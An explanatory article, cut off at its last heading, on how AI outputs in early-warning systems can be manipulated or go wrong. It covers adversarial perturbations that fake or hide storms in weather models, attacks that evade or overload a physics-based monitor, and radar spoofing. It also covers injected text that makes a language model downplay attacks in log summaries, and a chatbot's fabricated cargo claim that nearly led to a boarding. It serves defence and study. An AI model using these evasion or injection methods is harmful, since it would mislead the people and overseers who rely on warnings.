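# Manipulated AI Outputs in Alerting and Early-Warning Systems

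## How a warning chain works and where AI enters it

An early-warning system detects signs of danger and alerts people early enough for them to protect themselves. Such systems warn of missile attacks, storms, earthquakes, sudden decline in hospital patients, and intruders in company networks. In several of these fields, machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their rules from examples, now do part of the work. That gives adversaries a new target. Someone who can manipulate a model's output may be able to trigger a false alarm or prevent people from being warned of a real danger.

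A warning chain is the sequence of steps between a danger and the people who need to be warned. It runs from sensor to detection, combination of sources, human assessment, alert and response, and ends with a cancellation if the alarm turns out to be false. Weather researchers already use this concept. Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues (2023), in *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain*, point out that even the best possible forecast is essentially useless when communication between two links fails. Errors can also pass from link to link, because a false reading that gets past the first stage looks like any other data at the second.

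### One false signal from sensor to cancellation

On 4 December 2025, people in Nevada and California received a phone alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. No earthquake had happened. The alert came from ShakeAlert, the early-warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for the West Coast. The false alert was an accident, and the USGS later explained its cause.

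The false alert began with bad sensor data. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the data came from five seismometers near the state border. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres were malfunctioning. A fourth had a faulty instrument, and the fifth, in a built-up area, reacted to local noise. Sensing of this kind needs neither AI nor scientific instruments. In Google's system, described in Stogaitis's *Android Earthquake Alerts* (2025), an ordinary phone lying still sends a signal and a rough location to a central server when it registers shaking.

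A detector then has to distinguish the start of an earthquake from other ground motion. The older method compares the signal's recent average with its average over a longer period and flags a jump. Wind, cars and trains also cause jumps, as USGS's *Improving Earthquake Monitoring with Deep Learning* (2021) explains. AI is well established at this stage in seismology. Neural networks that mark the arrival of seismic waves "now serve as the common tool", according to *QuakeConsensus* (2026), and some feed live monitoring. *Real-time processing of distributed acoustic sensing data for earthquake monitoring operations* (2025) describes one that reads ground motion from a fibre-optic cable at Ridgecrest, California. When that paper was written, the regional seismic network was using the model's detections from 8 points along the cable.

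Next, software works out which detections belong to the same event. *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning* (Meier, Ross and colleagues, 2019) describes ShakeAlert as requiring detections at four or more sites before it issued an alert. Five bad stations satisfy that rule, but these five errors were not independent, because a single communications failure accounted for three of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several apparently independent sources wrong together. The automatic event summary from ShakeAlert (2025) also lists no reporting station within 100 km of the supposed epicentre, which is odd because a real earthquake shakes the nearest instruments first.

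Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to help merge satellite and radar data for missile warning. They infer this from official statements of intent, since much of the system is secret. Under the US rule they describe, at least two independent sensor systems must detect a threat before an alert is issued.

ShakeAlert leaves no time for a person to check an alert before it goes out. According to its summary, the message preceded the predicted shaking in Carson City by about seven seconds. Hurricanes allow days of warning, so forecasters can work in the middle of the chain. WJXT's *National Hurricane Center teams up with Google AI to improve hurricane forecasts* (2025) reported that the US center began using a Google DeepMind model in June 2025, at first only to evaluate it. During that season, forecasters began to use AI models as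 guidance beside the older physics-based ones, according to the center's science officer in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

Sources disagree about how much the forecaster still adds. Hogsett says the official forecast beats any single model over many storms. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts for the second season running, citing verification data from a former branch chief at the center. If that is right, forecasters have good reason to defer to the model, but the habit of deferring would be a problem if someone tampered with the model's inputs.

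Under a fixed rule, ShakeAlert sends a message to the Wireless Emergency Alert system when it estimates a magnitude of 5.0 or more, and that system reaches phones across the area of expected shaking. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that a false alert told people hundreds of miles from the supposed epicentre to drop and hold on to something sturdy. USGS removed the event from its website moments later. In a cancellation notice reproduced by 2 News Nevada (2025), the agency confirmed that there had been no earthquake and said it was still investigating why the alerts had gone out.

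The US military has a more formal procedure. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction on missile warning that US Strategic Command released under freedom-of-information law. Newer rules may have replaced it. Under the instruction, a unit that has released a false missile report must immediately send a cancellation message and then announce the cancellation on a voice conference.

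### Accident and attack

The causes USGS lists for the Carson City alert are all ordinary faults, and none involves an attacker or an AI model. Ordinary errors can also keep warnings from going out. When a magnitude-7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, Google's phone system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. About ten million people were close enough to get the highest-level alert, but the system sent only 469 of these alerts, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Google's researchers blamed limitations in the detection algorithms. When they changed the algorithm and simulated the same earthquake, the system produced ten million highest-level alerts.

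An adversary can cause either result on purpose. In an induced false alarm, the adversary triggers an alarm for an event that is not happening. In a suppressed alarm, the adversary prevents or delays a true alarm, or gets it dismissed. The Turkish case was an accident, but it shows that an adversary might suppress an alarm by lowering a magnitude estimate by a few points, without blocking any messages. Half a million people received a message that morning, but it was the lower-level one for light shaking, which does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, and the earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m.

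An accident and an attack can look the same to an operator. But a seismometer breaks at a time nobody chose, and repairing it usually ends the problem, while an attacker chooses the time, studies the repair, and tries again somewhere the tests did not cover. Error rates measured against noise are therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform against an attacker.

### Hit rate, false alarms and the threshold

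Engineers describe a detector by its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of real events that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event that trigger one. Most detectors give a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm.

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 on quiet days and on 3 on days with a real event. With the threshold at 1.5, the system catches 93% of events and gives a false alarm on 7% of quiet days. Raising the threshold to 2.5 reduces false alarms to 0.6% of quiet days, but the hit rate falls to 69%. Because the two curves overlap, any threshold that prevents more false alarms also misses more events. Only a better detector, which moves the curves further apart, improves both rates. If scores on event days were centered on 5, the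 threshold of 2.5 would catch over 99% of events with the same 0.6% rate of false alarms.

Both kinds of change occur in practice. US tornado warnings improved their hit rate during the 1990s, with a small increase in false alarms. Glahn (2005), summarising an analysis by Brooks, reports that this pattern fits a change of threshold with the quality of the warnings roughly constant. Quality itself improved when USGS fed deep-learning results into a copy of its national earthquake system, running beside the live one. The copy produced fewer false associations and found slightly more earthquakes. USGS cautioned that very large earthquakes are rare, so the training data contain few of them, and the older methods may still be best for those events.

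Where to set the threshold depends on which error does more harm. The 2011 missile instruction states that the rate of anomalous reports is adjustable but "can never be eliminated". Under it, commanders in a war zone, with short-range missiles minutes away, get the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Warning of an attack on North America, which may bear on the use of nuclear weapons, has to be unambiguous.

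An earthquake system that waits for data from more stations makes fewer mistakes but gives less warning. Meier and colleagues note that places near the epicentre may then get none.

### How far to believe one alarm

A person who receives an alarm most wants to know whether it is true, and they can't judge that from either number. They need the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of issued alarms that turn out to be false. Despite its similar name, it differs from the false-alarm rate because it also depends on how common the event is.

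Published accuracy figures are easy to misread for this reason. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% true positives and 99% precision for a magnitude-6.2 earthquake in Turkey in 2025, equivalent to a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm ratio of 0.01. Because these figures come from a single real earthquake, they don't measure how often the system raises an alarm when there is no earthquake.

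Meier and colleagues' best classifiers also reached 99.5% precision on data in which half the records were earthquakes, which implies that they mistook about 0.5% of the noise records for earthquakes. The Southern California network had logged 946,000 noise triggers in about two and a half years, or roughly a thousand a day, so even a classifier this good would wrongly flag a few every day. The number would be five at most, and probably lower, because the researchers had discarded much of the easy noise from their data. Warning systems wait for detections from several stations because of these false alarms.

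With missile attack the event is far rarer still. Take a daily chance of attack of 1 in a million, a hit rate of 0.99 and a daily false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative. Tornadoes come often enough for *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* to track three decades of hits and false alarms, and for an inspector general to find that the service has missed its detection goals since 2011, as E&E News' *NWS failing to meet tornado warning standards, IG finds* reported. Nobody has such a record for nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. If p is the chance of attack, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

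p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

which here comes to about 1%. It is easier to see as a count over a million days, first without an adversary and then with one who has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of successfully faking an alarm.

| Over a million days | Noise only | Noise and an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | about 1 | about 1 |
| False alarms from noise | 100 | 100 |
| Faked alarms | 0 | 1,000 |
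| Share of alarms that are true | about 1% | about 0.09% |

An alarm that is true 1% of the time still raises the probability of attack ten-thousandfold, which is ample reason to check other sensors but no reason to retaliate. The adversary in the last column makes each alarm about eleven times less informative without changing the detector's hit rate.

Suppressing alarms also makes their absence less informative. With a hit rate of 0.99, a day without an alarm lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million. If the attacker can suppress the alarm half the time, a day without one lowers the estimate only to about 1 in 2 million.

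The table understates the risk from faked alarms because it spreads them evenly over the years, like noise. An adversary would save them for when an alarm is most believable. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 a day. If noise were the only source of false alarms, an alarm on such a day would be true about 91% of the time, and officers would be right to take it very seriously. If an adversary also has a 1 in 10 chance of faking an alarm that day, the probability that an alarm is true falls back to about 1%, but officers who do not suspect a fake will still believe it is 91%.

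Safeguards may also be weakest during a crisis. The 2011 instruction requires operators in the regional missile-warning system to take two separate actions before a launch message goes out in peacetime, but the site commander can reduce that to one in a crisis.

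## False inputs to detectors and forecasting models

An adversary can fake or hide an event by changing the data a warning system reads, without altering its software. If a machine-learning model reads that data, the change can be very small. A small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output, is called an adversarial perturbation. Since 2025, researchers have built such perturbations for several leading AI weather models, always in experiments on archived data. These attacks left the trained models unchanged, unlike data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from.

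### Why a chosen change succeeds where noise fails

Weather models can cope well with random errors in their input data. Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, added random noise to the data from which an Nvidia model forecast the path of a 2018 hurricane, running 30 forecasts at each noise level. With noise of up to 10% of each variable's natural variation, the forecast track stayed close to the real one, and even at 50% the forecast storm headed in roughly the right direction. The model failed only when the noise raised or lowered the readings on average. Its forecasts then became nonsensical within a few steps, which a forecaster would notice.

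Random errors do little harm because they mostly cancel out. Suppose g lists how strongly the output responds to each of n input numbers, and a change to those numbers has total size r, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A random change typically moves the output by about r|g|/√n, where |g| is the size of g measured the same way. An adversary who knows g can push every number in the direction that helps, in proportion to its influence, which moves the output by r|g|, or √n times as far. One global weather state in Google's GenCast model has over five million values, so the factor would be more than 2,000 if the model responds roughly in proportion to small changes.

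*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared random noise with deliberately chosen input changes on FourCastNet, an earlier model whose developers had shown that moderate random noise barely affects its forecasts. The chosen changes both shifted the forecast markedly, though they were smaller in total than that noise. They were 0.565 times its size when the researchers altered only surface temperature, and 0.105 times when they confined the change to part of South America.

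These ratios understate the size of the changes, though. The random noise covered all 20 of the model's variables, while the first attack changed only one. Per altered reading, its change was about two and a half times the random noise. The regional attack also fell short of its aim, disturbing temperatures over South America without producing the pattern the researchers had chosen.

In general form, the attacker has to

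choose δ to minimise D(f(x + δ), y), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

Here x is the true data, δ the change, f the forecasting model and y the forecast that the attacker wants. D measures the distance between two forecasts, and ε is the largest change that would still pass for normal measurement noise. The attacker picks a y with a storm to cause a false alarm, or a y with calm weather to suppress a true one. A larger ε gives the attacker more control over the forecast but makes the tampering easier to notice.

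### The attack on GenCast

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) presents a working attack on GenCast, which forecasts in twelve-hour steps from the two latest global weather states. GenCast produces each step by refining random noise 40 times, so two runs on the same data give different forecasts. An attack has to work despite this randomness, and calculating its exact effect through all 40 refinements takes too much computing power, so the researchers used an approximation. Two older methods, built for attacking image generators and robot controllers, never pushed the forecast to the thresholds for extreme wind or rain within the noise the attack was allowed to add.

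That limit was based on how weather centres prepare their data. They combine readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations into one global grid, a process called data assimilation. Satellites supply roughly 90% of the readings. The combined grid always differs somewhat from the previous short-range forecast, a difference meteorologists call the background error. Imgrund and colleagues let the attacker raise the noise by at most 0.25% of that error's standard deviation, with changes that averaged zero for each variable. About 100 satellites feed the European weather centre's system, so on average one satellite accounts for more than 1% of the observation error. Imgrund and colleagues therefore consider 0.25% a cautious estimate of what an attacker could do with one compromised satellite.

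For the main test, they drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and gave each a random date in 2022. They changed the data two days before that date and tried to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain at the site. Weather counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal normal by more than a 99th-percentile threshold.

| Forecast quantity | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Share of those attacks detected | Average change at the full 0.25% |
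|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | 3.07% | +30.7 m/s over 12 hours |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 2.96% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain | under 0.05% | 0.20% | +221 mm in 12 hours |

A wind of 30.7 metres per second is 111 km/h, comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. The attack needed somewhat more noise at sites far from the equator but still stayed within its limit.

The detection figures come from a statistical test for excess noise. The researchers gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the natural noise level is constant and that the defender knows it exactly. The same test detected the two older attacks more than 95% of the time in five of six cases. However, the low detection rates apply to the smallest noise increase that produced an extreme forecast. An attacker who used the full 0.25% to produce hurricane-force winds would be easier to detect, but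 the study gives no rate for that case.

The noise limit and the test both use totals for the whole grid. A change can stay within a global total and still be concentrated in one region, where a comparison with neighbouring readings might expose it. Weather centres already run such checks. Imgrund and colleagues argue that these checks would miss the attack because they were designed for natural errors, but the paper's measurements cover only the global test. The abstract's statement that the attack changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements" should also be read with care, because the experiments limited the total strength of the change and allowed it to affect every point on the grid.

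### Hiding a real storm

The same researchers then tried to conceal three historical events that GenCast forecast correctly without tampering. They used the full 0.25% two and a half days before each event peaked.

Cyclone Amphan struck Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. An attack using false inputs to a forecasting model removed all the predicted rain from the target region. The intermediate forecast steps looked plausible, with the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land. A forecaster looking for a sudden, unnatural jump would not have found one.

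The attack on the European heat wave of 2006 was less precise. It targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave but also removed the extreme temperatures from neighbouring areas. It lowered temperatures too far, producing forecasts of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which would probably make a forecaster suspicious in the middle of a heat wave. Imgrund and colleagues note that an attacker could avoid such low forecasts by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

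For Hurricane Katrina (2005), the researchers moved the forecast storm instead of erasing it. They lowered the forecast wind near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast, and the predicted track shifted to make landfall there. The storm's centre of low pressure also moved, although the attack targeted only wind. People relying on a warning based on that forecast would have prepared in the wrong place. All three events were hand-picked demonstrations, so they cannot be used to estimate how often concealment would work.

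### What a real attacker would still need

The attack requires full knowledge of GenCast's internal parameters, which is a reasonable assumption for now because the developers of most leading weather models publish theirs. An attacker who could only submit data and observe the forecasts would need far longer. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for this type of attack, would take about 500 days on a model that runs every twelve hours.

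Keeping a forecasting model secret may protect it less against cruder attacks that only make its forecasts worse. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that such attacks were easy to construct without any knowledge of the model, on benchmark data that included road traffic and river flow. The paper leaves steering a forecast to a particular false value for future work.

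A bigger limitation is that Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished grid, while a real attacker would control only some of the raw readings that go into it. Data assimilation would blend those readings with many others and with the previous forecast, which might erase the attacker's chosen pattern. The researchers argue that their noise limit already allows for this, and that a polar-orbiting satellite passes over each point about twice a day. They also expect future AI systems to forecast directly from raw observations, which would let an attacker calculate the necessary changes to each reading. But they did not run tampered readings through an assimilation system, so their claim that one satellite is enough remains an estimate.

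Attackers have interfered with weather data before, using simpler methods. In September 2014, hackers compromised four websites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and temporarily disrupted satellite imagery, as Arif and colleagues recount. More recently, French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, after odd spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites the Paris case as a sign of what such attacks could do. Neither incident involved a calculated perturbation, but the second suggests that people may falsify readings for money.

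The attacker also has to keep tampering until people act on the false forecast, because weather centres issue new forecasts as new data arrive. These updates could also help the attacker. Each new grid builds on earlier ones, so a patient attacker could spread smaller changes over several days. Imgrund and colleagues left that possibility for later work.

Their version of GenCast was also small. They ran five forecasts at a time on a one-degree grid, whose cells can be over 100 km wide near the equator, and took the median change. With five forecasts, three have to shift before the median does. A larger set would show forecasters more clearly how much the individual runs disagree. An attack that shifted most of them might still leave a suspicious spread, but a test with five forecasts can't settle whether it would.

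Finally, the experiment went no further than the forecast. The authors write that their false events would trigger early-warning systems, but they measured only whether a number crossed a statistical threshold. If a storm appeared in a single AI model, forecasters would still have to believe it was real, even though they could see that the physics-based models disagreed.

Imgrund and colleagues consider a formal version of this check, in which a physics-based model reviews every extreme forecast from the AI. This would not catch an attack that conceals an extreme event, because a forecast of calm weather triggers no review. Forecasters who compare both models every day would see a disagreement whichever model predicted the extreme event, but they could not conclude much from it, because AI models sometimes pick up real extreme events earlier than physics-based ones. Imgrund and colleagues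 recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources are fully trustworthy.

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, a 2026 study that also uses GenCast, distinguishes small changes that could occur in the real atmosphere from those that exploit flaws in the AI model, and places Imgrund and colleagues' attack in the second group. If that is right, a physics-based model given the same tampered data should not produce the false storm. Running both models on the tampered grids would show how much protection comparing their forecasts offers.

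### Steering a cyclone track

Forecasters often need a storm's track more than a full weather map, and a separate program may extract the track. Deng and colleagues attacked a system that paired GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, with TempestExtremes, a program that finds cyclones in a forecast using fixed rules, such as requiring low pressure and a warm core.

In tests on ten major cyclones, an attack that altered GraphCast's input data produced about 65% of the intended false tracks, compared with 4% for the best rival method. A track counted as a success if at least half its positions lay within two degrees (roughly 220 km) of the target, so many of the successes were approximate.

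The permitted changes were much larger than in the GenCast study. Each value could move by up to three standard deviations, and some of the altered values fell outside the range of the researchers' data on 285 real cyclones. The highest altered value for one measure of upper-air pressure patterns exceeded the natural maximum by about 8%. A simple check for impossible or unprecedented values might have caught that value.

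The attack also worked less well over longer distances. For Hurricane Zeta of 2020, the researchers could erase the forecast track or shift it by an average of 180 or 240 km. At 480 km the false track did not follow the intended path, and at 755 km no false storm appeared, though the real one still vanished from the forecast. For this storm, at least, it was easier to suppress a true alarm than to create a distant false one.

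### Why anomaly detectors miss chosen changes

The obvious defence is an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and flags anything that doesn't fit. Deng and colleagues tested one against their own attack. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of clean inputs, it caught 30% of the tampered ones. It caught 10% at a stricter 2% threshold and none at 1%. After they adjusted the detector using examples of the attack, it caught 80% at the 5% threshold and 70% at 2%, but still none at 1%.

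Even the better detector would be awkward to use, because if new data arrive every six hours, a 5% threshold produces a false flag about every five days. The test also covered only ten storms, and the attacker did not respond to the improved detector.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested what happens when the attacker does respond. In its system, a model uses sensor data from simulated jet engines to estimate how many operating cycles each engine has left, and an AI agent then decides whether to order maintenance. The attacker induces a false alarm by slightly altering the sensor data to trigger urgent maintenance on a healthy engine.

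The researchers compared several defences, first against a fixed attack and then against an attacker who knew how each defence worked and adapted the attack to it. The figures are the share of data samples from healthy engines that the attacker could turn into false alarms.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Attacker adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | not applicable |
| Training the model on attacks | 3.7% | 48.5% |
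| Anomaly detector | 0% | 50.4% |
| Physics-based monitor | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The anomaly detector has a perfect result in the first column, but it failed against the second attacker because its score has no physical meaning. That attacker can search for data that look normal to the detector but still shift the estimate far, here by a median of 54 cycles.

The physics-based monitor relies on the fact, which an attacker can't change, that an engine's remaining life never increases and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The monitor compares each new estimate with its recently accepted estimates for the same engine, and passes the decision to a person if the estimate has risen, or fallen too fast, by more than a set tolerance. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can still stay within the tolerance, but the damage from one step then has a known limit. On clean data, the monitor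 referred 2.7% of cases to a person.

### The slow drift

Arunkumar and colleagues also ran attacks continuously from the point where each engine began to wear, as a patient attacker could. With only a simple check that the estimate lay within a fixed range, the standard attack caused false alarms in 100% of the samples from healthy engines. The physics-based monitor cut that to 14.2% and flagged every attacked engine before the first wrong order went out.

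Then the attacker lowered the estimate a little at a time, keeping each step within the tolerance. This caused a false alarm in 63.8% of the samples, and the monitor flagged none of the engines in time. The monitor accepted each lowered estimate and used it as the reference for the next one, so the reference fell with each step. Four steps could be enough to cause a false alarm. The 63.8% figure is an upper bound, because the researchers assumed an attacker who could set the estimate to any exact value at every step.

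The best fix would be a reference that the attacker cannot influence, such as a physical inspection. When the researchers updated the reference only at inspections every 25 cycles, the drift succeeded 48.0% of the time. With inspections every 50 cycles, it succeeded 65.5% of the time, slightly more often than with no inspections, because the old reference no longer matched the ageing engine.

Weather forecasting may have a similar weakness. Data assimilation compares new readings with a short-range forecast based on earlier readings, so an attacker who tampered with readings gradually might shift the forecast used to judge later ones. None of these studies tested this.

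In the engine attack, making a failing engine look healthy was much harder than making a healthy one look like it was failing. The attack could lower an estimate of remaining life by a median of 67 cycles but raise it by only about 9. Sustained suppression of warnings succeeded 22.1% of the time, with or without the monitor. The attack on the Hurricane Zeta forecast showed the opposite pattern. Which error is easier to cause therefore seems to depend on the model, and designers have to test for both.

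The monitor also made a new attack possible, in which the attacker deliberately sets it off instead of hiding from it. In one test, this sent 96.1% of decisions to human staff. No wrong order went out, but the automated system had in effect stopped working. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this attack but offer no defence against it.

Physical checks have also done well on road traffic. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) found that training a model on one attack gave only partial protection against another. A program that checked for sensor readings that violate the physics of traffic beat the strongest such training in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its margin was widest on an attack new to both defences. How much physical checks help elsewhere depends on how strict the physical rule is. An attacker has more room to fake plausible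 data about a storm, which can strengthen or weaken within hours, than about an engine, which cannot regain lost life.

### False tracks on radar

A sensor attack can involve large changes to the readings. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can deceive a radar, which measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. The attacker records the pulse and plays it back after a delay, which determines the distance the radar reports. By varying the delay, the attacker can make an object appear to follow a chosen path.

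An anomaly detector that has learned which paths are possible will accept a false radar track that follows one of them, because it cannot determine whether the object in front of the radar actually moved that way. A recording of a healthy patient replayed to a hospital monitor would pass for the same reason.

Fang and colleagues therefore add a second check. A model uses previously accepted readings to predict what an uncompromised sensor should report next, and the system discards sensors whose readings are too far from the prediction. In their experiments, the worst-case error could come close to that of a system given a list of the sensors under attack, even when the attackers knew the defence and controlled many sensors.

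This result is weak evidence about operational missile warning. The study's example was connected vehicles, which share measurements of objects they are already following. Its check needs a history of trustworthy readings, but a real missile launch first appears as a new object with no earlier readings. The study also did not test infrared satellites or the software that missile-warning centres use. It shows that a false track can get past a detector trained on normal data, but not how often that would happen in a real warning centre or whether a second kind of sensor would expose it.

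## Language models that read, sort and write warnings

Warning work also involves a lot of text, such as intercepted messages, shipping records, news reports and computer activity logs. Military analysts and computer-security teams now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to read this material, pick out what matters and draft reports. An error at this stage can reach a commander as a well-written sentence. In spring 2026, such an error brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

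### The Chinese ship

The story became public on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article based on four anonymous sources and republished by nuclear-news. During the US war with Iran, an analyst at a special operations command was working on intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii.

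The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government files and misidentified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

The report circulated across the US military, which planned to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military planes were in the air. Officials looked into the report's origin only shortly before the operation. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military then called off the operation, according to the AFP account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

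This was an error, and nothing in CNN's account points to an attack. Much remains unknown, including what the ship was carrying, where it was going, why the chatbot failed and what made officials check again. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to its request for comment, so the account relies on the four sources.

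One of them told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That claim goes well beyond what the sources described, a boarding that did not happen.

### How rewriting removes doubt

An analyst who reads an answer in a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote it and can ask which document mentions the cargo, but someone who reads the same claim in a standard intelligence report has little reason to ask. According to Lillis and Cohen, military officials trust this format. They trust it because analysts normally check claims before writing such a report, but the second use of AI put this claim into the format without that check.

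The claim had lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and how people or programs had changed it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot identifies cargo correctly 30% of the time and standard reports are right 90% of the time. A commander who knew the claim came from the chatbot would ask for more evidence, but one who saw only the report would think the claim was three times as likely to be true as it was.

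Readers can also misjudge how many sources support a claim. The chatbot had used both public information and intercepted signals, so a reader might have assumed that two kinds of intelligence agreed. If neither mentioned nuclear components and the chatbot supplied the connection, the chatbot was the claim's only source. It is unclear from CNN's account whether that happened.

Language models also distort ordinary text when they summarise it. Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, cites 2025 tests by the European Broadcasting Union in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. The tests predate the current models, and the figure covers every kind of misrepresentation, so it does not show how often summaries drop a "possibly" that was in the source.

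An attacker can make such losses far more common. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small and old OpenAI model, summarise artificial security logs of attacks. When they added text that imitated the end of a finished analysis, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. The model almost never explicitly labelled the logs "benign", so software that checked only the labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. Forcing the output into fixed templates reduced the share of failed summaries to 38%.

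A person could still catch the error by checking the original sources, as the officials in the ship case eventually did. But officials told CNN that different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no common way to verify the results. Proposed verification standards would fill that gap. Several of CNN's sources also said that younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools uncritically, though experiments on trust in AI advice are better evidence of this than colleagues' impressions.

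### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Language models sometimes give a definite answer when they do not know. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with several thousand factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines, counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

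wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The November figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese business-news article, gives the same two figures for Google's models.

| Model | Developer | Date of figure | Guesses when it does not know |
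|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

OpenAI's guessing rate has fallen a great deal, but not steadily. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the newer Astra was back up at 59%. The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed only 4% of the time when it ran at medium effort instead of high.

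A rate of 59% is a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) was 67, so it got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly. An analyst who has seen such a model give many correct answers may find it hard to spot the wrong ones.

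These figures are only indirect evidence about the ship, because the benchmark tests what a model remembers, while the chatbot was drawing a conclusion from intelligence files. The figures do show that buying one of the best models does not remove the problem, and that developers can get the rate far lower than most have.

### Fabricated evidence

An adversary could cause the same kind of false report on purpose by planting false material for the model to find, corrupting its training data, or hiding instructions in the text it reads.

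When an intelligence tool also draws on public information, an attacker can plant false material without access to military computers. A forged cargo listing, a doctored photograph or a staged video could enter the chain just as genuine material does. If several websites copied the forgery, it could look like several independent sources. The input need not look abnormal, just as a false radar track can follow a plausible path.

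An experiment on malicious software gives some idea of how well planted text can mislead a language model. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a coherent cover story to malicious program files, presenting each one as a legitimate security product. The programs' behaviour stayed the same, and their suspicious features remained visible. Of the 35 files that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly judged malicious, it judged 30 harmless once the cover story was added. When the researchers instead inserted plain commands to change the verdict, none of the 35 verdicts changed.

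GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted better, but they often rated the files as less serious and expressed less confidence. That can still help an attacker, because security teams usually deal with the most serious alerts first. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini to verify the claims it read, the number of harmless verdicts roughly halved, but it still judged 42.9% of the malicious files harmless.

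Newer models have since overtaken all three. The experiment used text inside program files to suppress alarms, whereas a forged cargo listing would set one off. It doesn't show how a current model would treat a forged photograph or video, which depends partly on whether the model has anything independent to compare it with. Choi and colleagues recommend provenance checks that separate verified facts from an attacker's claims. The officials reading about the ship also lacked such checks.

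### Poisoned training data

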